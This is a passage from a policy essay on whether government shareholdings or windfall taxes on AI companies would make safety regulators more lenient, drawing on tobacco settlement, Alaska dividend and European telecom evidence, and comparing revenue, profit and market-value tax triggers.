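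Public facilities broke the rules more often. Relative to the average, public power plants and hospitals were about 9% more likely to be out of compliance in a given year, and about 20% more likely to be "high-priority violators", the category for serious failures. Public water utilities committed 14% more health violations than similar private ones and 29% more monitoring violations, such as failing to test the water often enough or to report problems promptly.

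Konisky and Teodoro then looked only at facilities that had broken the rules. Regulators were about 20% less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital than a private one, a difference of 5 percentage points. They were also 1% less likely to punish public plants and hospitals in any way, and 3% less likely to take formal action against a public water utility. Neither of these last two differences was statistically significant, so the evidence of leniency comes mostly from fines.

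Konisky and Teodoro offer a political explanation. A fine on a public hospital takes money from the same public that the regulator serves, and no regulator can realistically close a town's only water supplier. Public agencies also have allies who can help them overturn a penalty. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court and administrative battles over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, then won an exemption through legislation.

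None of this requires the regulator to own anything. Local governments owned 302 of the 346 public power plants in the data, while federal and state agencies enforced the Clean Air Act. A fine on an AI company with a 5% public stake would also fall mainly on private investors. So the results are decent evidence that regulators go easier on public bodies, but they don't help much in judging whether a falling share price would sway a regulator. Konisky cautioned against drawing simple conclusions from the research, such as a general case for privatisation, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

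The government's stake in Intel should be a better guide because it is a minority holding in a large American technology company. Morin says the 9.9% stake was originally worth roughly $8.9 billion. Intel's share price then rose, and by July 2026 the stake would have been worth more than $40 billion, about as much as 5% of OpenAI. During 2025 the government also took 15% of the rare-earth producer MP Materials, stakes in two other mining companies, and a "golden share" in US Steel, which usually carries veto rights.

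Intel is a poor test of safety regulation, however, because the government does not normally decide whether a new processor is too dangerous to sell. Any favouritism would more likely appear in export licences, tariffs or government purchasing. To detect it, a researcher would need to compare how agencies treated Intel and its competitors before and after August 2025, but little more than a year has passed since then.

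The European results make it plausible that a large stake weakens a regulator who answers to the government. They give much less reason to expect a 5% stake to do so.

### A public voice inside the company

Some supporters of public ownership expect the opposite effect. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose a one-time tax that AI companies would pay in shares. They want the tax to work alongside regulation, without giving the government a controlling interest. They argue that an owner has direct access to information and can act before harm occurs, whereas a regulator often reacts afterwards. For example, a public director at OpenAI might have learned of GPT-5.6's cyber capabilities while the company was still planning the launch.

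Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that public involvement could pause or delay some kinds of AI development, and they think the harms of AI justify this. They also accept that a public fund might earn less than a private one, as many public pension funds do, because profit would be only one of its aims. If the people voting the shares care more about safety than returns, public ownership might make the company more cautious.

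Senator Sanders makes a similar case. He wants the government's votes and board seats to give it the power "to block decisions that hurt our citizens". Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) quotes him and supports his goals, but prefers another method. Vice President Vance has talked about influence as well as money. He said that workers whose lives AI has transformed should have "a seat at the table", as Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* reported.

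Under the U.S. Senate bill, a seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund, vote all its shares and place as many directors on each company's board as those votes allowed. The commission would have to promote five goals, which do not include high returns: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill would protect the fund's directors from legal challenge when they advance these goals against the financial interests of the company or its other shareholders.

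These provisions answer part of the critics' argument. The bill's list of goals does not support scenarica's claim that the commission would have a duty to maximise returns and that its members would therefore be bound to object when a safety decision lowered the fund's value. A commissioner could vote to postpone a profitable model on public safety grounds and be doing what the law required.

But the bill does not rank the goals. Postponing a model might improve public safety but threaten the solvency of a company that needed the revenue, and the commissioners would have to choose. The bill gives them some protection from political pressure. They would serve five-year terms, the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and no more than four could belong to the same party. However, the president would choose all seven from lists supplied by the Senate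 majority leader and the Speaker of the House, who often belong to the same party.

The larger difficulty is that Congress, which writes the laws that regulate AI, would also have an interest in the fund because it would spend the money. Even if the commission ignored the fund's returns, it could do little to stop Congress from caring about them. Voters who received payments would have an interest too, and they would easily notice large changes like those in Alaska's dividend, which was $3,284 per person in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, according to figures in the bill.

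Board seats may also create a conflict of interest. If the fund's directors approved a model that later caused serious harm, investigators would have to examine the conduct of people the government had appointed. Regulators might hesitate to condemn a decision the government had helped make, even if the shares were worthless.

The votes would also have limited power. Half the votes on a board can usually block a proposal but not pass one. The bill forbids the commission from voting its shares in ways that coordinate the competitive conduct of rival companies. This sensibly guards against a government-run cartel, but it might also prevent the commission from making several companies delay similar models at the same time. A regulator would still have to make any rule for the whole industry.

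*Regulation and state ownership* also examined universal service, which means basic telephone service for everyone, including customers who are expensive to reach. It found no clear evidence that European governments were more likely to use companies they partly or wholly owned for such social goals without paying them to do so. Ownership alone does not seem to have made companies serve the public, though the result might not carry over to the Sanders bill, which has much stronger instructions than an ordinary shareholding.

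Bearer-Friend and Polcz also mention an advantage of the government holding the same kinds of shares as private investors, who would then have "common cause" with it in keeping up profits and the share price. This would protect the public from executives who tried to make its shares worthless. But critics would count it as a problem, because it would also give the government a reason to side with private shareholders when a regulator wanted to hold back a product.

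### Safeguards that keep the shares in public hands

*Is the age of purely private-sector AI coming to an end*, published by Tech Policy Press, supports public stakes only if the government is a passive owner. A separate public fund would hold the shares, and the ministries that regulate or buy AI would have no part in managing it. The law would cap or suspend the fund's voting rights, and any board seats would go to independent people with a narrow financial mandate.

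Giving the government non-voting shares makes it harder for a president to use them to control what a model may say or to punish a political opponent, but it doesn't remove the financial conflict that critics describe. A non-voting share usually loses as much value as a voting share when a regulator delays a product. Removing the votes also removes the public's say in company decisions, which Bearer-Friend and Polcz hope will make companies safer. The Treasury's stakes in banks during the financial crisis were largely non-voting, as scenarica notes, but they were also temporary. An expiry date reduces the conflict because a government that has sold its shares no longer has a stake to protect, but a permanent wealth fund has no date by which it must sell.

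A separate manager would help more, but mainly when the regulator is also independent. If a public fund held the OpenAI shares and a different agency reviewed the models, the agency's staff would not answer for the fund's results and might not know what it owned. In the GPT-5.6 case, however, the request to slow the launch came from the White House. A president who can influence the review and also takes credit for the fund's payments has both interests, however carefully Congress separates the fund from the agency. In the telecommunications research, the regulator's independence reduced the favouritism. Congress could make the AI regulator more independent whether or not it created a fund.

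A government that held an equal percentage of every leading AI company would have less reason to favour one of them. If a review of GPT-5.6 sent customers to Anthropic and Google, the fund would recover part of its loss on OpenAI through its other shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz similarly argue that small holdings spread evenly across an industry carry less risk of corruption than large investments in a few companies. If the other companies refused to match OpenAI's offer, the government would own part of one competitor and nothing of the rest, which is probably the worst arrangement for fair regulation. Even equal stakes would give the government an interest in the whole industry's profits, and so a reason to oppose strict rules for all of it.

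Congress could also give the shares directly to citizens. Axios mentioned investment accounts for American households as one possible destination for OpenAI's stake. If a safety decision then lowered the share price, the loss would fall on millions of voters instead of the Treasury. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think giving citizens shares would be a good way to compensate them but a poor way to influence companies, because most small shareholders are passive.

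A fund that owns a little of the whole stock market would reduce the conflict much further, and The State of AI includes such a fund among its alternatives to direct stakes. If the fund has $42.6 billion and OpenAI makes up 1% of the market, the fund holds $426 million of OpenAI shares. A 10% fall in the company's value then costs the public $42.6 million instead of $4.26 billion. If companies that depend on AI make up 30% of the market, a rule that lowers all their values by 10% costs the fund about $1.3 billion. That is still substantial, but it is less than a third of what a fund invested only in AI companies would lose, and gains elsewhere in the economy might offset some of it.

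But such a fund would have almost no influence over any particular AI company. If companies contributed their own shares, the fund's managers would need to sell most of them to buy the rest of the market, and the government would have the original conflict of interest until they finished. Bearer-Friend and Polcz oppose an immediate sale because it would give up the public's voice. To start with a broad fund, the government would need cash, most obviously from a tax on AI companies' profits, but a tax would also give the Treasury an interest in how much those companies earn.

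## Whether a tax leaves the regulator any freer

A tax can give the state as large a financial interest in a company as shares would. The state gains 20 cents from each extra dollar of profit whether it taxes that profit at 20% or owns 20% of the company in non-voting shares. Yet scenarica, which expects public shareholding to weaken safety regulation, prefers a tax because "a taxing state can still afford to say no". It is not obvious why owning shares would compromise a regulator if a tax that gives the state the same financial interest would not.

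### The same share of the same profit

Suppose a regulator holds back a new AI model for several months, and the delay costs the company $10 billion of profit. Under a 20% profits tax, the state collects $2 billion less. With a 20% stake, the state's shares lose $2 billion of value. In the earlier rule for when an official orders a delay, the tax rate t simply replaces the ownership share s:

D > C + w × t × L

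D is still the damage the delay prevents, C is the delay's cost to customers, and w is the weight the official gives to the state's loss. L is now the profit the company loses.

The theory behind this comparison comes from Domar and Musgrave's *Proportional Income Taxation and Risk-Taking* (1944), which studied how an income tax affects investors' willingness to take risks. The effect depends on loss offset, a rule under which the state shares losses at the same rate as it taxes gains. Suppose a project will either earn $100 million or lose $50 million. Under a 20% tax with full loss offset, the investors keep $80 million of the gain or bear $40 million of the loss. The state gains $20 million or pays out $10 million, as a partner who owned a fifth of the project would. The project is as risky as before, but the state now carries a fifth of the risk.

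Without loss offset, the state shares in a company's gains but not its losses, so the tax is less like an ownership stake and leaves the regulator slightly freer. Suppose a company expects a profit of $4 billion, and a delay turns it into a loss of $6 billion. A state with a 20% stake, or a 20% tax with full loss offset, is $2 billion worse off. With the same tax but no loss offset, it loses only the $800 million it would have collected. American law is somewhere in between, because a company can set its losses against later profits, so the Treasury eventually bears its share if the company becomes profitable.

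*Taxation and Risk Taking* generalises the result to a whole economy, showing that many taxes amount to some combination of a tax on wages, a tax on wealth and a change in the government's own investment portfolio. Desai, Dyck and Zingales make the point in terms of ownership, describing the state as "de facto the largest minority shareholder in almost all corporations".

Some reformers would give the government actual shares in place of the tax. The economist Dean Baker would have companies hand over non-voting shares roughly equal to the target tax rate, so a 28% tax would become a 28% stake. The government would then receive the same dividend per share as any other owner. CEPR's *The Simple Clean Route on Corporate Tax Reform* argues that this "just changes the form" of the government's existing claim on profits. The Washington Post's *How Trump’s Sovereign Wealth Fund Could Solve a Tax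 Problem* (2025) proposed a similar exchange to fill President Trump's planned sovereign wealth fund.

The United States already shares in company profits, much like a shareholder, through its 21% corporate income tax. If the company in the example pays the full rate, the delay costs the Treasury $2.1 billion even without a windfall tax or any government shares. OpenAI's proposed 5% stake would apply to profit after that tax, raising the government's total share of each extra dollar of profit from 21 cents to about 25 cents. Senator Sanders's proposed 50% stake would raise it to 60.5 cents. A 50% windfall tax on after-tax profit would do the same for each dollar above its threshold.

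OpenAI has no profit to tax, so the government does not yet collect the 21 cents from it. Even so, anyone who thinks an extra four cents would make regulators lenient has to explain why the first 21 cents have not. The most plausible explanation is that officials barely notice the Treasury's interest in any one company's tax bill, but would notice a block of shares. The advantage of a tax over shares, if it has one, is therefore a smaller w.

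### Why officials might care less about a tax

A government that collects a cash tax gets no votes or board seats, so it cannot help approve a release that its own regulators later have to investigate. But non-voting shares also keep the government out of such decisions, and a tax can give it votes, as the Sanders bill, legally an excise tax, would. Bearer-Friend and Polcz treat control rights as one of several design choices for a tax that companies pay in shares, and they mention a proposal to collect wealth taxes in interests that carry no control.

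Avi-Yonah (2026) argues in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* that regulation is the main reason to have a corporate tax, and that the government should hold a "golden share" with control rights in the leading AI companies. He also warns that if the government owns part of a company that causes harm, voters may blame the government for failing to prevent it. He presents this risk as a reason politicians might avoid investing, but it would also give a government that did invest a reason to be careful.

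A tax has one advantage over a public stake in a listed company, which is that the government's losses from regulating are less visible, because a tax claim has no daily share price. Suppose a safety rule lowers a company's profit by $1 billion a year forever, and investors discount future profits at 10% a year. The company's value falls by $10 billion at once, so a 20% public stake loses $2 billion on the day of the announcement. A 20% tax brings in $200 million less each year. The two losses have the same present value, but only the stake's loss is likely to make the news. A stake in an unlisted company shares much of the tax's advantage. The lost tax could also become visible if Congress were debating a law to restrict AI, because budget forecasters could estimate it.

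A tax also needs no fund manager, who might have a duty to make AI companies more valuable. Tax officials have no such duty. This difference again depends on how the tax or fund is designed. The U.S. Senate bill gives its commission goals other than returns, and a government that used windfall tax receipts to buy AI shares would need a fund manager.

A profits tax normally applies to every company that meets its terms, so the government has less reason to favour one of them than if it had negotiated a stake in OpenAI alone. The Sanders bill has the same advantage over a private deal because it is also a general law. A windfall tax can lose this advantage if its threshold is so high that only one company ever pays.

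Finally, money from a tax can be a small part of the general budget. According to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, the Congressional Budget Office expects the United States to collect $404 billion in corporate taxes and $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes in 2026. A $2 billion loss would be about 0.5% of the corporate tax revenue, and a safety regulator would have little reason to think about it.

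That could change if AI reduced the revenue from taxes on wages and a windfall tax made up the difference. A few AI companies might then fund a large part of government spending, and a regulator who proposed to stop a release would face pressure from the finance ministry to allow it.

Government-held shares may leave the regulator freer than a tax in one respect. Tax revenue arrives as cash every year, and legislators soon build it into their spending plans. Shares bring in little cash while AI companies pay no dividends, and Avi-Yonah notes that the government need not realise a loss when the price falls. A government can more easily ignore a fall in the value of shares it never meant to sell than a shortfall in this year's budget.

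So most of the supposed advantages of a tax over a stake depend on how each is designed. A small, non-voting stake spread across the industry, with an independent manager and no payouts, might compromise regulators less than a large tax that fell on two companies and paid for pensions.

### What the threshold adds

Under a windfall tax, unlike an ordinary profits tax, the state's interest depends on how close a company is to the threshold. The table compares a 20% stake with two versions of a 50% tax that starts at a profit of $50 billion. One version, a kink, taxes only the profit above the threshold, and the other, a notch, taxes the whole profit once the company reaches it. In each case a safety delay lowers the company's profit by $10 billion. The table leaves out the ordinary corporate tax.

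| Profit without the delay | State's loss with a 20% stake | State's loss with a kink | State's loss with a notch |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45 billion | $2 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $55 billion | $2 billion | $2.5 billion | $27.5 billion |
| $80 billion | $2 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |

Below the threshold, the windfall tax gives the state no additional reason to allow the model's release. This is the best argument that such a tax protects regulators, and the leading AI developers will probably be below the threshold for the next few years. Well above the threshold, the state loses two and a half times as much by blocking the model as it would with the stake. The companies will be richest in those years and their systems most likely the most powerful, so the tax leaves regulators freest in the earlier years, when they may need that freedom least.

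Near a notch, the regulator's decision determines whether the company owes the tax at all. Suppose that without a delay, a company earns $55 billion and pays half of it in tax. With the delay, it earns $45 billion and owes nothing, so it keeps $17.5 billion more and the state loses $27.5 billion. Its managers might then ask for a longer safety review and the Treasury for a shorter one, both with little regard for safety. A kink avoids this conflict. A capability trigger would make it worse if the agency that reviewed models also certified which companies were liable.

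The protection below the threshold is also weaker than the table implies. Officials who expect a company to cross the threshold in three years have a reason to help it get there. They also may not know what the company will earn this year. If it is equally likely to earn $45 billion or $80 billion, the expected loss from a delay under the kink is $2.5 billion, which is more than the loss on the stake.

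A threshold can give the state an interest in monopoly. Suppose two rival developers each earn $40 billion in profit, so neither owes the tax. If one takes all of the other's business and earns $80 billion, the state collects $15 billion. A government with 20% stakes in both companies would have a claim to $16 billion either way. The tax would therefore tempt competition officials to allow a monopoly in a way that equal shareholdings would not, unless the legislature applied the threshold to the industry's combined profit.

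### When states came to depend on cigarette money

No government has yet taxed an AI windfall, but American states have relied on payments from the tobacco industry for more than 25 years. In November 1998, 46 states dropped lawsuits over the cost of treating smokers, and the four largest cigarette companies agreed to make annual payments to them with no end date. Experts expected the payments to total more than $200 billion in the first 25 years. Haile (2011) argues in *Sin Taxes* that the settlement works much like a tax on cigarettes, because the payments depend partly on sales and the companies passed the cost on to smokers.

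The payments to the states were almost proportional to those sales. According to *Tobacco Securitization & Public Spending* (Johnson, Kioko and Abbas, 2013), a 10% fall in the major companies' shipments from their 1997 level reduced the payments by 9.8%, before an adjustment for inflation. The states could spend the money on anything. Between 2000 and 2005 they spent 30% of it on health, 22.9% on budget shortfalls and 3.5% on tobacco control, according to federal figures that Haile cites. In the budget crisis of 2003, California used about three-quarters of its payments to cover its shortfall, and Idaho used more than 90%.

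In March 2003, an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris, the largest of the companies, to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes. To appeal, the company had to post a $12 billion bond to guarantee payment if it lost. Philip Morris warned that the bond might leave it unable to make its payment of about $2.6 billion to the states on 15 April. Vermont's attorney general told state leaders that "they might not be getting money they have already spent" (Fairclough and O'Connell, 2003, *Once Foes of Big Tobacco, States Have Been Hooked*).

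The attorneys general of 37 states and territories asked the judge for a lower bond. They included Christine Gregoire of Washington, who had sued the industry in 1996. "My action today is not to bail out big tobacco", she said in a statement from the Washington State Office of the Attorney General, which stressed the health programmes the money supported. A week later the judge reduced the bond to $6.8 billion, and Philip Morris announced that it would pay the states on time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Slashes Philip Morris’ Appeal Bond*. KFF Health News' *Illinois Supreme Court Lowers Philip Morris USA Appeal Bond* reports that the judge had to restore the $12 billion bond in August after an appeal court ruled against him, but the Illinois Supreme Court lowered it again in September. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005.

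This episode suggests that a government that depends on an industry's money may struggle to stay neutral. Still, the attorneys general did not challenge the verdict, and they told Philip Morris that they would sue if it missed the payment. California had the most to lose, $330.7 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *37 Attorneys General Back Philip Morris*. Yet California Healthline's *States File Brief To Lower Philip Morris’ Appeals Bond in Illinois Decision* lists California and New York among the states that did not join, which suggests that money alone did not decide which states signed.

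The states' legislation is harder to excuse as a response to an emergency. Fairclough and O'Connell found that by April 2003, 16 states had limited the bonds that companies must post to appeal, and in four of them the limit protected only cigarette companies that had joined the settlements. Twenty-two states also had laws that could force small makers of cheap cigarettes out of the market unless they made payments of their own. The states had a reason to protect the large companies, because the settlement payments they received rose and fell with those companies' sales.

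The states also kept regulating. New York passed one of the country's toughest laws against smoking in public places while preparing to sell bonds backed by tobacco money. Two cigarette companies sued California over its anti-smoking advertisements. Johnson and colleagues report that cigarette consumption fell by 35% in the years after the settlement, and that by 2012 the states had received about $25 billion less than expected. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* gives a similar example from Britain, which collects a lot of tax from fossil fuels but has still promoted electric cars.

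Spending on prevention is more ambiguous. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids complained in *Real Issue in Illinois Case is…* that only 4% of the settlement money for 2003 went to preventing tobacco use. Haile suggests that the states' interest in cigarette sales may be part of the reason. It may be, but legislatures also neglect many prevention programmes that cost them no revenue.

The evidence suggests that governments' dependence on company payments did the most damage when a company's ability to pay was in doubt or when a new rival threatened the companies that paid. It did much less to stop ordinary health rules. The closest parallel for AI is therefore probably an enormous damages award against a developer whose system has caused a disaster, shortly before a tax payment that the government has already promised to spend. Dependence would probably interfere less with a 30-day review of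 a new model. Rules that are hard on small developers would also deserve suspicion, since they could protect the companies that pay the tax.

### Alaska's oil cheques

Yearly payments to citizens could spread this dependence from officials to voters. Alaska has paid its residents an oil-funded dividend for more than four decades. They also benefit from oil by paying no state income tax, which Alaska abolished soon after oil began to flow through the Trans-Alaska Pipeline in 1977.

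Alaskans have grown attached to the dividend. In a 1984 survey, 71% would rather have ended it than paid more tax. Quartz's *Alaska shows even people in the most conservative states prefer a basic* reports that a 2017 survey of 1,004 Alaskan voters found much deeper support for it, even with the prospect of higher taxes.

Alaskans' attachment to the cheque has not made them consistently protective of oil companies. In 2020, voters rejected a proposal to raise taxes on the state's North Slope oil fields, according to Ballotpedia's *Alaska North Slope Oil Production Tax Increase Initiative (2020)*. But Data for Progress' *Oil Taxes, Rural Subsistence, Public School Funding*, a 2025 poll, found 61% in favour of higher oil taxes and 30% against. Of five approaches to the state's budget deficit, only higher oil taxes had majority support. Opponents of a state income tax outnumbered supporters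 by 37 percentage points.

These results do not establish whether dividends make voters resist safety limits. A voter who wants a larger cheque has good reason to support higher oil taxes but might still oppose a ban on drilling. Alaska's fund also invests its oil money in a wide range of assets, so a rule that stopped a new oil field would hardly change next year's dividend. An AI dividend paid directly from a windfall tax would respond much faster. If the tax raised $50 billion, each American would get about $147, and a delay that reduced receipts by $5 billion would cost each of them about $15. Few people would campaign over that amount, but more might if the dividend had replaced their wages.

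### Budget rules that could protect the regulator

Congress could put AI safety and tax collection in separate agencies and keep the safety agency's budget independent of the tax. This would help with routine decisions, as regulatory independence did for Europe's telephone markets. The tobacco case shows the limits of this separation, since the people who intervened for Philip Morris were law officers, not tax collectors, and legislatures set the bond limits. Separate agencies, like a public fund, would still answer to politicians who spend the money.

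People disagree about how best to use the revenue. If Congress earmarks it for a particular purpose, the beneficiaries gain a stake in the companies' success. The attorneys general relied on that stake in 2003, when they said they were defending "innocent third parties" who used state programmes. If the money goes into general revenue instead, companies have no such group to point to.

Haile recommends the opposite. He would reserve revenue from harmful products for programmes that address the harm, so that when sales fall, the need for the money falls too. The idea is attractive, but the need can outlast the revenue. Smokers get ill decades after they start, and workers who lose their jobs to AI may need help long after a safety rule has reduced the companies' profits. Paying the tax into general revenue seems safer for a large national budget in which it is a small item. Haile's worry about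 dependence is more convincing for a state that must balance its budget every year, or a country that gets a tenth of its income from two AI companies.

A reserve would reduce the pressure in either case. Suppose a windfall tax normally raises $50 billion a year, and Congress may spend only the average of the last five years' receipts. If a delay lowers one year's receipts by $5 billion, spending falls by $1 billion a year for five years. The total loss is the same, but Congress doesn't have to cover it all in one year. In 2003 the states had days to prepare for a missing payment, and a year's income in reserve would have made their appeal to the judge much less urgent. A reserve works only if legislators leave it alone in bad years, when they most want to spend it.

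Some states went further and sold their future tobacco payments to investors, who would then bear the loss if people smoked less. Haile thinks this can free a state to discourage smoking. But California and New York had to promise some buyers that their governors would request public money if the payments fell short. Planning a sale can also create a new conflict, as when Virginia had to suspend a $767 million bond sale because of the Philip Morris bond dispute. The deals could also be very expensive. ProPublica's *How Wall Street Tobacco Deals Left States With Billions in Toxic Debt* found that some of the bonds promised investors as much as 76 times the amount borrowed. AI profits are much harder to forecast than cigarette sales, so investors would probably demand an even larger discount.

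Congress could also fix the tax rates before any company reached the threshold. Officials then could not offer a company a lower rate in return for cooperation, or threaten a higher one during a dispute over a model. This would protect companies from arbitrary treatment, but it would do little to reduce the government's dependence on the revenue. The 1998 tobacco settlement fixed its payment formula, and the states still went to court five years later to protect the money. A fixed rate may even strengthen the government's interest in the companies' growth, because it could collect more only if they earned more.

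## Revenue and profit as triggers

Three AI companies each have revenue of $20 billion a year. Company A spends $22 billion, company B $16 billion and company C $8 billion. One government taxes revenue above $10 billion at 5%, and another taxes profit at 25%.

| Company | Receipts | Costs | Profit | 5% levy on receipts above $10 billion | 25% profits tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 billion | $22 billion | −$2 billion | $0.5 billion | Nothing |
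| B | $20 billion | $16 billion | $4 billion | $0.5 billion | $1 billion |
| C | $20 billion | $8 billion | $12 billion | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |

The levy takes 12.5% of B's profit but only about 4% of C's, although C is the most likely to be earning a windfall. It also increases A's loss to $2.5 billion. The profits tax falls most heavily on C, but it collects nothing from A, which might have the most advanced model of the three.

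Revenue is harder to hide than profit because the customer also keeps a record of every sale, which a tax inspector can compare with the company's. A company has much more control over its costs, and therefore its profit, because it can decide when to buy equipment and how quickly to write it off. But revenue is not the same as a windfall, and Ramzanali lists an AI revenue tax and a windfall profits tax as separate options. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona combined the two when he floated a tax on "AI-based revenue windfalls" (*Kelly Releases AI for America, a Roadmap for Lasting Leadership*).

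A levy on receipts can also prevent worthwhile sales. If a company above the threshold can sell $100 of AI services that cost $97 to provide, it makes $3 before the 5% levy but loses $2 after it, so it would refuse the sale. Under a 25% profits tax, it would keep $2.25 and make the sale. Dario Amodei has suggested a 3% federal tax on revenue from the use of AI models, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Even that low rate would take half the profit of a company with a 6% margin, compared with a twentieth for one with a 60% margin.

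### Four financial triggers

A legislature could use revenue or profit alone as the trigger, measure profit against the size of the world economy, as the Windfall Clause does, or use the company's market value.

| Trigger | What the government measures | When it acts | How a company could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross receipts | Sales before any costs | Early, often years before the first profit | Delay sales, split the company, classify AI sales as something else |
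| Profit | Receipts minus costs | Late, once losses have ended | Bring costs forward, shift profit to affiliates |
| Profit relative to the world economy | Profit divided by world product | Very late, at a profit of about $118 billion under the Windfall Clause's illustrative schedule | The same methods as for profit |
| Market value | Total price of the company's shares | Potentially before the first sale | Stay private, negotiate funding terms that obscure the value |

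Sanders chose receipts as the trigger for his tax, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) called that "a savvy move", although the tax is not levied on receipts. The U.S. Senate bill counts receipts over a single calendar year, or over the company's tax year if the company prefers. A company that expected to finish December with $203 million of AI receipts could therefore ask a customer to delay a $5 million contract until January to stay below the threshold. Reported receipts also depend on accounting conventions. If a developer sells $100 of services through a cloud company that keeps $20, the developer might report receipts of $100 or $80, depending on which company the accountants regard as the seller.

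Profit comes much closer to measuring a windfall than revenue does. But Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* warns that the present tax system captures windfalls poorly and that real revenue "may be years away". Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that three Tax Foundation analysts nevertheless prefer taxing profits to denying tax breaks for data centres.

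The trouble with a profit trigger is that a company's profit depends on how quickly it deducts the cost of its equipment. Suppose a company takes in $50 billion, spends $20 billion on salaries and electricity, and buys $60 billion of servers. If it spreads the cost of the servers over six years, it deducts $10 billion this year and reports a profit of $20 billion. If it spreads the cost over three years, it deducts $20 billion and reports a profit of $10 billion. If the law lets it deduct the full cost immediately, it has a loss of $30 billion. A legislature that sets the trigger at "profit exceeding $15 billion" therefore also has to specify which depreciation schedule applies.

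Measuring profit against world product uses a figure that no company can manipulate, but the figure isn't very steady. Statisticians usually express world product in dollars, so it falls when the dollar strengthens. In 2015 it fell by about 5%, even though the world economy grew. A company whose dollar profit stayed the same could have crossed a threshold set as a share of world product simply because other currencies weakened.

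Market value can reach a threshold long before profit does, because it reflects what investors expect. But a private company's market value depends on its latest funding round, and new investors often receive special rights, such as getting their money back first if the company does badly. The headline valuation is calculated as if every share had those rights. *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) examined 135 American private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion and estimated that reported values averaged 48% above fair value.

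A market value trigger that creates a notch can also leave investors with no consistent way to value a company. Suppose the law takes $100 billion from any company worth more than $1 trillion, and one company would be worth $1.05 trillion without the tax. If investors expect the tax, they value the company at $950 billion, which is below the threshold, so it owes nothing. If they expect no tax, they value it at $1.05 trillion, so it owes $100 billion. Neither expectation can be right. *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger* (Sundaresan and Wang, 2015) analyses a similar problem with bank debt that converts into shares when the share price falls too far. A kink avoids the problem. For example, a 10% tax on value above $1 trillion would leave the company worth about $1.045 trillion, and investors who expected the tax would be correct.

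Companies would also get no refund of a tax on market value if that value later collapsed. Market value seems better suited to deciding which companies must report to the tax authority than to deciding how much they owe.

### How much of the revenue comes from AI

All the triggers except market value of a whole company need some way to separate AI from everything else when a company does both. (Even market value needs one if the law covers only the AI part.) Suppose a software company charges $30 a month for its office programs and sells an AI assistant separately for $20. It then combines them for $36 and has 100 million subscribers, who pay $43.2 billion a year. The AI revenue could be any of these:

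- $7.2 billion, if the law counts only the $6 price increase.
- $17.3 billion, if it divides the price in proportion to what the two products cost separately, which is roughly how accountants treat a bundle.
- $4.3 billion, if it uses costs, and the assistant accounts for a tenth of the cost of the bundle.

With a threshold of $10 billion, the company is liable under only one of the three methods. Attributing revenue to AI is even harder for search, because users pay nothing for AI-written answers and the money comes from advertisers, who might have bought the same advertisements anyway.

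The Sanders bill tries to solve this by making companies split off their AI businesses. After the split, a search company would have to buy its AI from an independent supplier at a negotiated price, so the supplier's receipts would come from actual sales. But a company must split only if its AI receipts exceed $200 million, so someone has to measure those receipts while the businesses are still together. Amazon and Microsoft clearly exceed the threshold. A medium-sized software company with a popular AI feature might have grounds for a long dispute, and losing it would mean giving up half of its AI business.

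Separation would also worsen a second problem, which is that AI companies sell to one another, so a revenue tax counts some of the same money more than once. Suppose a chipmaker sells $3 billion of chips to a cloud company, which sells $6 billion of computing to a model developer. The developer sells $8 billion of access to an app company, and the public pays the app company $10 billion. The four companies' receipts total $27 billion, so a 5% tax on them would collect $1.35 billion, or 13.5% of what the public paid. If one company did everything, the same tax would collect $500 million.

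The Tax Foundation criticises gross receipts taxes for this reason, since they apply at every stage of production and allow no deduction for costs. Letting each company subtract what it paid to other taxed AI companies would reduce the total tax to $500 million again, because the four would pay tax on $3 billion, $3 billion, $2 billion and $2 billion. That would make the tax resemble a value-added tax and reopen the disputes about costs that a receipts tax is supposed to avoid.

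A company that makes everything itself has the opposite advantage, because its internal transfers produce no receipts. *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), by Senator Ron Wyden's Democratic staff on the Senate Finance Committee, addresses this case. It proposes a tax on the gross receipts of data centre operators at a low single-digit rate. The largest operators would pay the tax on their actual receipts or on a "deemed minimum", whichever was higher. The minimum would consist of part of the cost of the buildings and equipment, the year's running costs, and a markup for profit.

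Suppose a company runs a data centre solely for its own chatbot. The relevant costs are $4 billion a year, and the law adds a markup of 25%, which makes the deemed minimum $5 billion. At a rate of 2%, the company owes $100 million, even though nobody has paid it for the computing. The staff suggest two tests for who should face this rule. One would cover operators with data centre assets that originally cost more than $25 billion. The other would cover any data centre that sold more than half of its services to a single customer, if that customer spent at least $2 billion a year on such services. The second test is meant to stop a large AI company from avoiding the rule by using a smaller operator's data centre.

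The deemed minimum is a sensible way to tax an activity with known costs, but it cannot capture a windfall because it is set by a markup on cost. If the chatbot in the example earned $50 billion from $4 billion of computing, the deemed minimum would still be $5 billion.

### Tokens, sales and kilobytes

Representative Greg Casar introduced a different kind of tax on 6 August 2026, in a bill that went to two committees (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026). His announcement, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), says the bill targets "large AI companies" but gives no minimum size. PRIA, a bill-tracking service, doesn't list a revenue or profit threshold either in its entry, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. According to PRIA, a company would become liable by developing, modifying or selling access to a qualifying foundation model,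 which is a large general-purpose AI model.

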